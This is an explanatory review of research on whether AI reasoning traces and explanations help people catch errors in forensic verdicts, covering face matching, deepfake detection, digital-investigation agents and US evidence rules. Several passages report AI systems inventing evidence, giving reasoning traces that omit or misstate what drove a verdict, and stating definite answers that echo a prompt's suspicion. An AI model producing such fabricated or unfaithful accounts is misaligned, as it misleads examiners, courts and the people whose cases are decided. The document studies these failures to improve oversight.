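Park and colleagues had a language model examine reasoning from six multimodal models. Missing steps were also the most common fault there, occurring in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning. A forensic trace might omit a tool that found nothing, which the action log would reveal, but the log wouldn't reveal an innocent explanation that the agent never considered.

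Readers also reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded more confident. They reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Park and colleagues say that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. These averages seem to include the reasoning without planted errors, since readers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed cases alone. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms too, making readers less suspicious in general but no worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

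The layout of a trace also affects how easily people find errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people six formats, some with a planted error. Participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning but only 57.1% of the time with a plan followed by its execution, yet slightly more people preferred the plan format (26% against 22%). They also raised false alarms more often with the plan (19.2% against 7.7%), but with so few participants that is only about five false alarms against two. The difference in locating errors is much harder to attribute to chance, so people's preferences are a poor guide to which trace an examiner can check best.

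A reader who finds a faulty step still can't be sure that the verdict is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on valid solutions to school mathematics problems and checked every trace they produced. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. A bad step is a reason to examine the evidence again, but it doesn't by itself support the opposite verdict.

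### Misreading which step mattered

Readers may also use a trace to work out what the verdict depended on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using reasoning from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B on easy arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version differed clearly in meaning from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the later one.

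Eighty people then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed part of a trace and asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a marked sentence. As a hint, people also saw the start of the sentence that the model wrote after the deletion. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same option, that option was right only 40% of the time.

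One of the published examples suggests a narrower interpretation of this result. In a problem about a runner, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model went on to a different remark. Most readers would probably look for an earlier sentence that mentioned 60 metres. There was one, but deleting it made no difference, perhaps because the model could still read the distance in the original problem.

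The experiment therefore measured what determined the model's next sentence, which could be a matter of style or order, and not what determined the final answer. A reader who picked the sentence about 60 metres would have got the test question wrong and still understood the arithmetic. Levy and colleagues do show that people can't tell from reading alone which sentences affect later ones, and that agreement among readers is little help. An investigator who reads "the noise map confirmed my suspicion" has no better way to tell whether the map mattered.

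### The argument from cheap verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations fail mostly because they are too hard to check. On this view, an explanation, including an account of how the AI reasoned, is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

The best evidence that explanations can work comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and this route passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

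The idea behind the experiments is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it unchecked. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance, because people could solve the maze about as easily as they could check the route. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where checking the route was much easier than solving the maze, highlighting it reduced overreliance, and accuracy rose.

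The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote the same route out in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, people accepted no wrong answers, although only 15 people were in that condition. Larger rewards also made people check more. They accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned $0.50 than when it earned $0.01.

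*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports a similar benefit for written reasoning. People who used an interactive graph found the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who read ordinary text.

These results are a good reason to change how agents present their evidence. A heat map laid over the photograph is closer to the highlighted route, and a paragraph describing the heat map is closer to the written directions. But errors in the maze were unusually easy to recognise, since anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. An examiner can confirm in seconds that a noise map shows a weak pattern over the man's jacket, but may still need expert knowledge to see that the pattern doesn't support a forgery verdict. An invented tool result is easier to catch, because the examiner can check it against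 the action log.

Faster checking isn't always more accurate. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that linked facts in a question to the places where a model's reasoning used them. With the highlights, people spent nearly 25% less time on each answer and accepted more of the right answers (84.5%, compared with 78.8%), but they became worse at recognising wrong ones and judged only 54.8% of those correctly. The highlights led readers quickly to the relevant facts but didn't expose mistakes in how the model had used them, and readers may have taken the highlights themselves as proof.

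### Showing the evidence next to the explanation

Another way to make checking easier is to show readers the underlying evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight news claims and could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

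| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. All three groups distinguished right from wrong verdicts fairly well, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with a study by Kim and colleagues (2025), whose participants had to follow links to outside sources and did so only 22% to 28% of the time.

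People given explanations were less likely to open all the documents. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% did so, compared with 83% in the group without them. Readers who had a written explanation apparently often treated it as a substitute for some of the evidence. This did no measurable harm with short news documents, but it could do more harm if an examiner skips the heat maps because of a trace.

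Everyone in that experiment could open the documents, so it can't show how much the documents helped. An earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), compared people who had ChatGPT's explanations, people who had retrieved passages, and people who had neither. On claims that ChatGPT explained correctly, people with its explanations were right 87% of the time, compared with 79% for people with passages and 61% for people with neither. On claims that it explained incorrectly, people with its explanations did worse than chance. People with passages were also less accurate on those claims, which may simply have been harder, but the drop was much smaller.

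In this experiment, the explanation was a better aid than the passages when it was right and a far worse one when it was wrong. For a forensic agent, the photograph and the tool output correspond to the passages. The comparison is limited because most adults can tell whether a news article supports a claim, but few can tell whether a sensor-noise map does.

### From puzzles and lay readers to forensic examiners

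None of the participants in these experiments worked as forensic examiners on real evidence. Most were online workers, and Lim and colleagues recruited in university classes. In the exam study, people usually couldn't check the answer themselves, so they were more like a police officer or juror reading about a noise map than a specialist who can rerun the test.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace on problems they said they couldn't solve. On problems they said they knew, they judged 80.0% correctly with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. A trace may help readers who have no other way to judge an answer and distract those who could have judged it themselves. However, the groups are small and participants sorted themselves into them, so the reversal may be chance.

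Chen and colleagues suggest that specialists may resist an AI's reasoning because they trust their own knowledge more, or may find it more convincing because it uses the technical language of their field. Suggestion can still influence trained experts, as it did when the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield.

Examiners also work under different conditions from the participants. They have far more at stake than a 50-cent bonus, and the maze results suggest that higher stakes should encourage checking. But they also have other cases waiting, and may have used an agent for months without seeing it fail. The participants had more reason to be alert, because the AI they used was wrong in a fifth to a half of cases.

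The effects that don't depend on the puzzle are the most likely to carry over to forensic work. A reader of any trace has trouble noticing what it leaves out, and can't recognise by reading alone which steps influenced the verdict. Examiners could also plausibly neglect their private knowledge, since this effect persisted despite a clear warning and an independent first decision. Only studies in which people perform forensic tasks can measure the size of these effects, since how often an examiner would accept a false "forged" verdict because of its trace depends on training, tools and the kind of evidence.

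## Forensic tasks in which a person decides with AI help

Face matching is a forensic task that researchers can give to almost anyone. Participants decide whether two photographs show the same person, much as a border officer compares a traveller with a passport photo. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people did this with advice from an AI. Participants saw the AI's verdict, and in one experiment also a score, but never a written explanation. The results show how people treat forensic advice that comes without a reasoning trace.

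### Two faces and a verdict

Kokje and colleagues used 200 pairs of photographs of men, half from a collection of white faces and half from a collection of Arab faces. Half of the pairs showed the same man twice. The advice came from Facenet, an openly available face-recognition model, which calculates a distance from 0 to 1 between two faces and classifies them as a mismatch if it is above 0.40. Facenet was right on 92.9% of the pairs it could classify. Its 14 errors were eight matching pairs classified as mismatches and six mismatched pairs classified as matches.

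In the first experiment, 94 students judged 192 pairs in four blocks. They had no advice in one block and saw Facenet's verdict in the other three, with a note describing the AI as 95% accurate, 70% accurate, or of unknown accuracy. The two percentages were fictitious, since Facenet supplied the advice in all three blocks.

Compared with no advice, the odds of a correct decision were 34% higher when a note put the AI's accuracy at 95%, 36% higher when its accuracy was unknown, and 19% higher when the note put it at 70%. The 19% increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Participants did best on average when they had no accuracy figure, but the three kinds of advice did not differ significantly from one another, so this is weak evidence for hiding an AI's accuracy from its users.

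Participants scored 19.3% higher when Facenet's advice was right than when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they also scored lower than they did overall without advice. Kokje and colleagues attribute the drop to overreliance, which probably explains part of it. But the 14 face pairs Facenet got wrong may also be hard for people. A fairer comparison would use people's scores on those same pairs without advice.

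### What it takes to beat the AI

On average, participants with advice did not outperform Facenet alone in any of the three experiments. A person can improve on an AI only by correcting more errors than they introduce. If the AI is right 92.5% of the time, someone who rejects one in 20 of its right answers loses about 4.6 percentage points of accuracy and must correct 62% of its errors to break even. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same person would do worse than the AI even if they corrected every error.

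In the first experiment, 30 people outscored Facenet with the 95% note, 31 with the 70% note and 40 with unknown accuracy. However, 30 people also outscored it in the block without advice, so beating the AI does not in itself show that someone used it well. Chance also played a part. Someone whose true accuracy is 90%, which is lower than Facenet's, would still get at least 45 of 48 pairs right about 28% of the time, and so exceed Facenet's average accuracy.

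The second experiment tested a more realistic mix of cases, since few travellers carry someone else's passport. Seventy-eight people judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different men. Facenet was wrong on three pairs in each block. The share of mismatches did not significantly affect overall performance, but people tended more towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare.

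The number of people who outscored Facenet rose from 13 in the balanced block to 26 and then 29 as mismatches became rarer. This increase is weak evidence of their skill. In the block with the fewest mismatches, a person who answered "match" every time would have accepted every impostor and still scored 38 out of 40, or 95%, compared with Facenet's 92.5%.

A false positive in this task means accepting an impostor, and people did worse on mismatched pairs than on matching ones. The experiment can't show how often people would accept impostors at a real border, because the block with the fewest mismatches had only two pairs of different men, and Facenet's advice was wrong on one of them.

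### Adding a similarity score

In the third experiment, 75 people judged 160 pairs of faces. For half of the pairs they saw only Facenet's verdict, and for the other half they also saw its similarity score as a percentage. They answered on a six-point scale from "definite mismatch" to "definite match".

The score raised average performance by 1.13%, all of it from pairs on which Facenet was right. When Facenet was wrong, people did slightly worse with the score than without it, although this difference was not significant. The score also made people more certain of their decisions.

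People could have used the percentages to spot answers that were more likely to be wrong, because Facenet's errors tended to lie close to its cut-off, which corresponds to a similarity of 60%. But to someone who doesn't know the cut-off, 62% looks like moderate support for a match, when the model could easily have answered the other way.

Kokje and colleagues point out that the score didn't explain the verdict, and suggest that the extra information simply increased trust in the AI. They contrast their results with those of Mueller and colleagues (2024), who showed people a score instead of a verdict. People were no more accurate overall, but their answers were less biased than with a verdict alone. People may weigh the evidence when they see only a score, but accept the verdict when they see both. This explanation is tentative because the two studies differed in other ways.

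### Examiners who work from ranked lists

Fingerprint examiners have long used a simpler kind of computer advice. A program searches a database and returns a ranked list of the most similar prints, and the examiner compares each one with the print from the crime scene. The program doesn't explain its ranking, but the order suggests which prints are more likely to match.

In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror and colleagues (2012) tested whether the ranking of candidate prints affects examiners' decisions. They placed 3,680 lists of 15 candidates among the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded the match or called it inconclusive. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, even when the true match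 appeared further down.

This is stronger evidence about forensic practice than an online experiment with volunteers, because trained examiners made the decisions in their usual work. A forensic agent that calls one region of a photograph the most suspicious also gives its reader a ranking, and might draw attention away from other regions in the same way.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) describes a similar task, in which passport officers searched for a matching face in lists chosen by the algorithm their office used to detect identity fraud. Ordinary review staff, who did this work daily, were about as accurate as untrained students. Specialist facial examiners, who had more training and made more detailed comparisons, were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group. Experience with an AI tool therefore does not replace skill in the task. Results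 from lay participants may not apply equally to specialists, and not every professional user is a specialist.

### Deepfake videos with a model's prediction

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh et al., 2022) reports two online experiments in which 15,016 participants tried to identify deepfake videos. People and a leading detector were similarly accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. In one experiment, participants judged a video, saw the detector's estimate of the probability that it was fake, and could then revise their answer.

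Groh and colleagues report that people with access to the detector's prediction were more accurate than either people or the detector alone. This differs from the face-matching result, perhaps because people and the detector made different kinds of mistakes. Wrong predictions still often made people less accurate, even though they had already answered before seeing them. Participants saw only a number, so the experiment can't show what a written explanation would have added.

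### Examiners against an expert system

In October 2026, Magnet Forensics (2026), which sells software for digital investigations, announced a study in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* comparing trained examiners with the AI expert system in its product Magnet Verify. Twenty examiners gave opinions on the authenticity of 14 video files of known history, including camera originals, edited videos, social media content, AI-generated media and some files designed to be hard to classify.

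Magnet Forensics' summary, *Evaluating the use of a novel expert system*, reports that the system performed "22% better than a human". The summary doesn't specify whether this means 22 percentage points or 22% more correct answers. If examiners were right 70% of the time, the system would have been right 92% of the time on the first reading and about 85% on the second.

Fourteen videos are too few for a precise estimate on either reading. One different verdict would change the system's score by seven percentage points, and even a perfect score would be statistically compatible with a true accuracy as low as 77% on videos of this kind. More examiners would improve the estimate of human accuracy on these 14 videos, but wouldn't show how accurate the system is on other videos.

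The company also has a commercial interest in the result. An American Academy of Forensic Sciences conference programme lists Brandon Epstein and Bertram Lyons as presenters of the study, and Magnet's announcement identifies Epstein as one of its specialists. Publication in a journal gives some protection against error, but a test by an independent laboratory on files Magnet had never seen would be more convincing.

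As Magnet describes it, the study compared examiners with the system but didn't have them use it, so it can't show whether an examiner who read the system's conclusion would correct its mistakes or adopt them.

The system does leave a record that examiners could check. According to Magnet Forensics' *Making media authentication easier to understand with automated analysis*, it turns the results of many tests on a file's structure and metadata into short written conclusions, such as "strong support" that a file is not a camera original. Users can trace each conclusion through a decision tree to the tests behind it, and logs let them repeat the process. If the system works as described, the tree determines each conclusion, so the record shows how the conclusion was reached, which a language model's free-form reasoning may not do. A bad rule in the tree could still make a conclusion wrong.

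Magnet also says the summaries let investigators and prosecutors assess files without deep technical expertise. Those readers would be the least able to notice a bad rule or a misleading test result. The study Magnet announced tested trained examiners, so it provides no evidence about readers without that expertise.

### Explanations that people like

Other studies did show people written explanations of forensic verdicts, but mainly asked for their opinions of the explanations. *LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rewrites technical explanations for lay readers. It first uses FakeShield, the detector whose explanations Tan and colleagues audited, to mark and explain the suspicious regions of an image. A second model puts that explanation into plain words, and an image editor then produces a guess at what the original looked like.

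Fifteen people tried the tool on ten images each. They preferred the simplified explanation in 65.3% of cases and said it reduced their mental effort in 81.3%. Twelve said the experience had made them more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. The simplified explanations scored significantly higher for clarity and ease of understanding, but not for perceived accuracy (p = 0.30).

The LayLens study didn't measure how often people accepted wrong verdicts, so these ratings can't be turned into an error rate. All ten images in the study were fakes. A person who concluded that every image was fake would have been right each time, and might also have felt more confident.

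A clear explanation can also make a false claim easier to accept. In Tan and colleagues' audit, FakeShield sometimes invented evidence. If it invents a strange shadow under a teddy bear, the second model may repeat the error in a short, friendly sentence. The error can also affect the reconstructed picture, because the editor follows an instruction based on the explanation. If the detector wrongly flagged a genuine object as an insertion, the tool could produce a convincing picture without it, and a reader might take that picture as confirmation that the object was inserted.

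The collection *XPlainVerse* pairs many of its fake images with both a technical and a simple explanation. Raters preferred the simple version for general users (46.5% to 38.3%) and the technical version for technical users (73.9% to 7.5%). These preferences can help someone design a report for two audiences, but they don't show which version would help either audience reject a wrong verdict.

The raters also judged the model-written technical explanations better grounded than those by human annotators, by 60.3% to 32.5%. That is closer to a test of accuracy, but people found the evidence itself hard to judge. They called 44.9% of the fakes that had passed the collection's quality checks real and 46.1% manipulated, much as they did with genuine photographs. Five annotators who could see the original beside each of ten fakes also agreed only partly on what showed that the images were fake,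 with an average evidence score of 0.44 out of 1.

People's preferences may even conflict with what protects them from error. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide first. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The task was not forensic, but a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could reject the design that best prevents overreliance.

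### Safeguards for examiners

The most common proposal is that examiners record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence from other fields that this reduces overreliance. They also report that in early face-matching studies it changed how people relied on the AI and how confident they felt, but did not significantly change overall accuracy. In the deepfake experiment, wrong predictions misled people even after they had answered for themselves. Recording a judgement first also makes later changes of opinion visible, as it does in fingerprint work. That may justify the small amount of extra work even if the procedure prevents few errors.

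Warnings seem to be less effective. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann (2018) in which some participants were told to ignore the AI's verdict. These participants were still more accurate when the verdict was right than when it was wrong, so it appears to have influenced them. If an agency doesn't want a verdict to affect an examiner's first opinion, it should keep the verdict off the screen until the examiner has formed one.

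The same experiment suggests that long periods of good performance can be dangerous. After participants completed a round with only correct advice and received feedback, they relied on the AI more and made more errors when it later failed. An agency could counter this by occasionally giving examiners cases of known origin on which its agent is wrong. These cases would also show how many of the agent's errors its examiners catch.

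Another option is to send people only the cases the AI is uncertain about. Facenet's errors clustered near its cut-off, so a person who reviewed only the pairs near it would see many of the errors and have fewer chances to overrule correct answers. But this would miss any mistakes the AI made confidently, because nobody would review them.

Hiding the ranks and shuffling the order of a candidate list would remove the bias towards the top. It would also remove useful information, because the program ranks more similar prints higher, so examiners would probably take longer to find a true match.

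In *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)*, Krishnan and Hofmann (2021) propose that a model's results should follow the steps firearms examiners use in their own comparisons. They argue that people can read an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion. A gun barrel leaves scratches on several separate bands around a bullet, often six. If two bullets came from the same gun, a single rotation should line up all the bands. Given a model's score for every pair of bands, an examiner could check whether the high scores fit a single rotation, as they would under a microscope. The proposal has a sound rationale, but a trial would be needed to show whether it reduces errors.

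### A trial that would isolate the trace

The studies differ in who made the decisions, what the AI supplied and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Participants | What the AI supplied | Accuracy with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokje and colleagues, first two experiments | Lay people | Verdict | Measured |
| Kokje and colleagues, third experiment | Lay people | Verdict, with or without a score | Measured |
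| Dror and colleagues | Fingerprint examiners | Ranked list | Measured |
| *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* | Students and passport officers | List of candidates | Measured |
| Groh and colleagues | Mostly lay people | Score | Measured |
| Magnet Forensics | Trained examiners | Nothing, as the AI worked separately | Not measured |
| Narang and colleagues | 15 users | Visual aids and written explanations | Not measured |
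| *XPlainVerse* | Raters | Written explanations | Not measured |

None of these studies gave examiners the same AI verdict with and without its reasoning trace and then counted their errors. A field experiment outside forensics offers a starting point. Lane (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, compared people who screened 48 health proposals without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with recommendations and a written rationale. A forensic version could use photographs of known history and give examiners one of five sets of material:

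| Condition | What the examiner receives |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The photograph and the usual tools |
| Verdict | The same, plus the agent's verdict |
| Log | The same, plus the agent's tool outputs and action log |
| Trace | The same, plus the agent's reasoning trace |
| Substitute trace | As in the trace condition, but with reasoning written by a model that knew only the photograph and the verdict |

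Examiners in the log and trace conditions would have the same tool results, so comparing the two conditions would isolate the effect of the written reasoning. The substitute trace would test whether that reasoning needs to come from the agent. If examiners did equally well with the substitute, any benefit would come from having an orderly argument to read rather than from an account of how the agent reached its verdict.

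The researchers would need to count false positives, missed forgeries and inconclusive answers separately. Each examiner should see a given photograph only once, and different examiners should see it under different conditions, so that a few hard images don't all end up in one condition.

The trial would also have to be large. Suppose examiners accept 40% of the agent's false "forged" verdicts when they have the log, and the trace lowers this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 350 judgements of false "forged" verdicts in each condition, and more if some examiners are more trusting than others. If 7% of the agent's verdicts were false "forged" verdicts, each condition would need about 5,000 judgements in total.

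Researchers could save time by including more of the agent's errors, but examiners who often see an agent fail may check it more carefully than they would in casework. If 100 examiners each judged 50 photographs per condition, the study would collect 5,000 judgments per condition, and each examiner would see only three or four false positives in each condition.

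## Agents in digital investigations, and what courts ask for

When investigators use an agent to examine phones, disks and server logs, its tool calls are mostly commands and database queries. The results are text, such as file names, messages and times, which a language model can read directly, without having to detect faint patterns in pixels. The model can still misread a record or draw a wrong conclusion from records it has read correctly.

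*Deep Reasoning and Large Context Windows* (2025) recommends models that reason in steps for digital investigations, because legal and forensic processes require every inference to be auditable. Investigators could then check each step for implausible claims, inconsistencies or bias. Michelet, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Hey GPT-OSS, looks like you got it*, examined how good such steps are and whether good steps accompany correct answers.

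### Grading the reasoning on four investigative tasks

Michelet and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It runs on local hardware, so investigators can read all of its reasoning and needn't send evidence to an outside company. The researchers put the evidence for each task into the prompt, and the model ran no tools. The study therefore covers how a model reasons about evidence, but not how it searches for it. The model had to:

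- decide whether a chat was relevant to a case
- read the command history of a suspect's laptop and decide whether someone had used it to attack a server, and which server
- write a method for answering an investigative question
- use a timeline of computer events to decide whether someone had stolen a file and whether the internet connection was active

The model did each task five times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 runs. The analysis excludes two runs that hit the length limit.

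The evaluators divided each reasoning text into steps and counted four kinds of fault: factual errors, logical errors, conclusions stated before the reasons for them, and unnecessary steps. The score for each kind was 1 − (faults ÷ steps), and the reasoning score was the average of the four. A text of 20 steps with one factual error, no logical errors, three premature conclusions and four unnecessary steps would score (0.95 + 1 + 0.85 + 0.80) ÷ 4 = 0.90. They graded the final answer separately, on whether it was correct and gave a satisfactory justification.

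| Task | Reasoning score | Correctness of answer | Satisfactory justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a chat | 0.92 | 100% | 100% |
| Command history | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a method | 0.86 | 16% | 80% |
| Timeline | 0.96 | 60% | 21% |

The timeline task had the highest reasoning score, but its answers were much less accurate than those for the chat and the command history. Michelet and colleagues plotted the reasoning and answer scores of all the runs, found no clear trend, and concluded that reasoning quality did not directly affect answer quality.

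That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Every answer on the first two tasks was fully correct, so better reasoning couldn't have improved them. That leaves only 29 runs on two prompts as evidence. Serious mistakes in long texts also barely change the score. One logical error in a 50-step text lowers the reasoning score by only 0.005, even if the whole answer depends on that step. The study does show that an examiner shouldn't treat a high average score as a sign that the answer is right. The researchers would have had to alter the reasoning to find out whether it affected the answer.

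The grades are also somewhat subjective. Three evaluators divided the runs among themselves, and Michelet and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators probably didn't all judge the same way.

On the method-writing task, the evaluators found 80% of the justifications satisfactory, but the answers scored only 16% for correctness, partly because the scoring penalized unrequested additions that were wrong. The model also confused the names of forensic products and often recommended a write-blocker, a device that prevents changes to a disk during copying, for smartphones, where it isn't practical. A reader without forensic training could easily accept such an answer because it is well argued.

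The timeline task shows how a reasoning text can help. The evidence couldn't settle either question, but the prompt required a yes or a no. The model's reasoning text discussed this difficulty, but its final answer was definite and always matched the suspicion stated in the prompt. An investigator who read only the answer would not have known about the difficulty. A simpler remedy might be to let the model answer "inconclusive", as fingerprint examiners can.

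More reasoning didn't always help. At the low setting, the reasoning texts were too short to explain the answers. At the high setting, they became repetitive, and on the timeline task they included speculation, for example that the timeline came from another machine. On the command-history task, the answer often appeared at the start, with the evidence listed afterwards.

Michelet and colleagues consider the reasoning useful as "supporting details" for an investigator checking an answer, but they advise against presenting it in court as the explanation of that answer.

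### Measuring accuracy on evidence with a known history

Forensic software is easier to grade than reasoning because researchers can compare its output with a known right answer. Wickramasekara, Densmore and colleagues (2025) used this approach in AutoDFBench, a benchmark for forensic programs written by language models. They tested 121 cases in two programming languages, with ten attempts at each case, and found significant limitations in the code from general-purpose models. *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, by Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon, proposes a standard way to measure how well language models analyse forensic timelines. Their proposal was inspired by the US programme that tests conventional forensic tools.

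Both efforts cover only single parts of an investigation. To test a whole agent, researchers would need a device whose complete history they know. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, describe a suitable way to prepare one, although they used it for another purpose. They carried out a series of planned actions on a computer, saved a copy of the disk after each one, and compared successive copies to find what each action left behind. With such a disk, researchers could count the events an agent found, missed and invented.

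### A file opened at 14:02

Suppose a company in Berlin suspects an employee of stealing a customer list. An agent examines the employee's laptop and writes that the employee opened the list at 14:02 on 6 March 2026. The building's door records show that the employee left at 14:30, which seems to fit.

The action log contains the agent's query to a database of recently opened files. An examiner reruns the query on the same copy of the disk and gets the same record, with the time "2026-03-06 14:02:00". The record has no time zone. The agent assumed Berlin time, but nothing in the log supports this.

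The examiner opens a test file on another computer with the same software and finds that the program records times in UTC, which is an hour behind Berlin in winter. Someone or something therefore opened the list at 15:02 Berlin time, about half an hour after the employee had left. The query and its output were correct, but the conclusion was wrong.

An examiner can rerun a query exactly, like an image filter, but can't check the agent's sentence that way because it combined a record with assumptions about the time zone and who was using the laptop. The examiner has to break the sentence into separate claims and look for records that could test each one.

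| Question | What replaying the log can establish |
|---|---|
| Did the agent examine the right copy of the disk? | Yes, if the log holds the copy's hash, a short code calculated from its contents |
| Which version of the tool ran? | Yes, if the log recorded it, and the examiner can then check whether another version gives a different result |
| Did the query return this record? | Yes |
| Is 14:02 Berlin time? | No, because this depends on how the software records time |
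| Did the employee open the file? | No, because a colleague or a backup program could have left the same record |
| Why did the agent choose this query? | No, and any reason in the agent's text may not be the real one |
| What did the agent never search for? | No, because a replay repeats the same searches |

The last limitation may be the most serious. If the laptop also held a record of a remote login at 15:00, but the agent never queried the login records, the replay would succeed at every step without revealing the login. An examiner who knows what a thorough search should include can use the log to identify the places the agent didn't search, but then has to search them.

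### Rerunning the agent

Replaying an agent's queries is different from running the agent again. Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on its user's computer, because investigators are likely to find such agents on the devices they examine. Its session files record the conversation, tool calls and reasoning text. But repeating a request may leave different traces, because the agent's choice of tools depends on the model, the computer and everything already in its context.

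A forensic agent built this way could make different queries on a second run and reach a different conclusion, even though every query from the first run replays perfectly. Removing the randomness from the model's text generation can make its output repeatable, but a repeatable agent would also repeat a time-zone mistake on every run. Michelet and colleagues removed the randomness in 12 of their 60 runs, and those 12 included both runs that failed to finish and most of the cases in which the model got stuck repeating itself.

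OpenClaw stores notes and loads them into its context in later sessions. If a forensic agent did the same, information from one case could influence its searches in the next, and replaying the queries wouldn't reveal this. OpenClaw also writes some event logs to a temporary folder, where they may soon be deleted. A laboratory could avoid both problems by starting each case with an empty memory and saving the prompts, the model version and all the logs with the case file.

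### Links from findings to records

Some commercial tools link each finding to the material it is based on, as Magnet Forensics claims for Magnet Verify. The study the company announced didn't test whether such links help people find mistakes.

A link, like an action log, can expose an invented record. But in the Berlin case the link would lead to a real record, and the reader would still have to notice the missing time zone.

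Links also can't show what a tool missed. Suppose a tool reports 40 findings and the linked records support 38 of them. A reader who opens every link would find the tool right 95% of the time. But if the laptop held 60 relevant records, the tool found only 63% of them. An independent test should report both figures, and measuring the second requires a device with a known history.

### Expert witnesses and Rule 702

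In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony

- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- is the product of reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

Furman (2026) confirms in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule covers AI that a testifying expert uses to reach a conclusion. Furman is the judge who chairs the committee, which drafts changes to these rules. In the Berlin example, an expert who relied on the agent would have trouble meeting the fourth requirement because the time zone was not checked, even though the query was reliable.

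Rule 702 allows judges to consider both explanation and validation. An official note from 2000 requires witnesses who rely mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to their conclusion. The Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision also lets judges consider a method's known error rate, the kind of evidence that PCAST regards as indispensable. But judges decide how much weight to give each factor, so the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone has measured a particular agent's error rate.

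### The proposed rule for AI evidence without an expert

Rule 702 may not apply if a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program and has no idea how it works. To close this gap, the committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to such evidence. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad, and some argued that an expert should always be required.

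At its meeting in May 2026, the committee preferred a new draft limited to artificial intelligence. The draft would ordinarily require the party offering the evidence to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The note that accompanies the draft says that when nobody can explain a system, a court should in most cases find that its reliability has not been established. But the party could make up for the missing explanation by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by presenting evidence, such as validation studies, of a low error rate. It is less certain that an explanation could make up for missing validation, because the note also tells courts to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances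 similar to the case.

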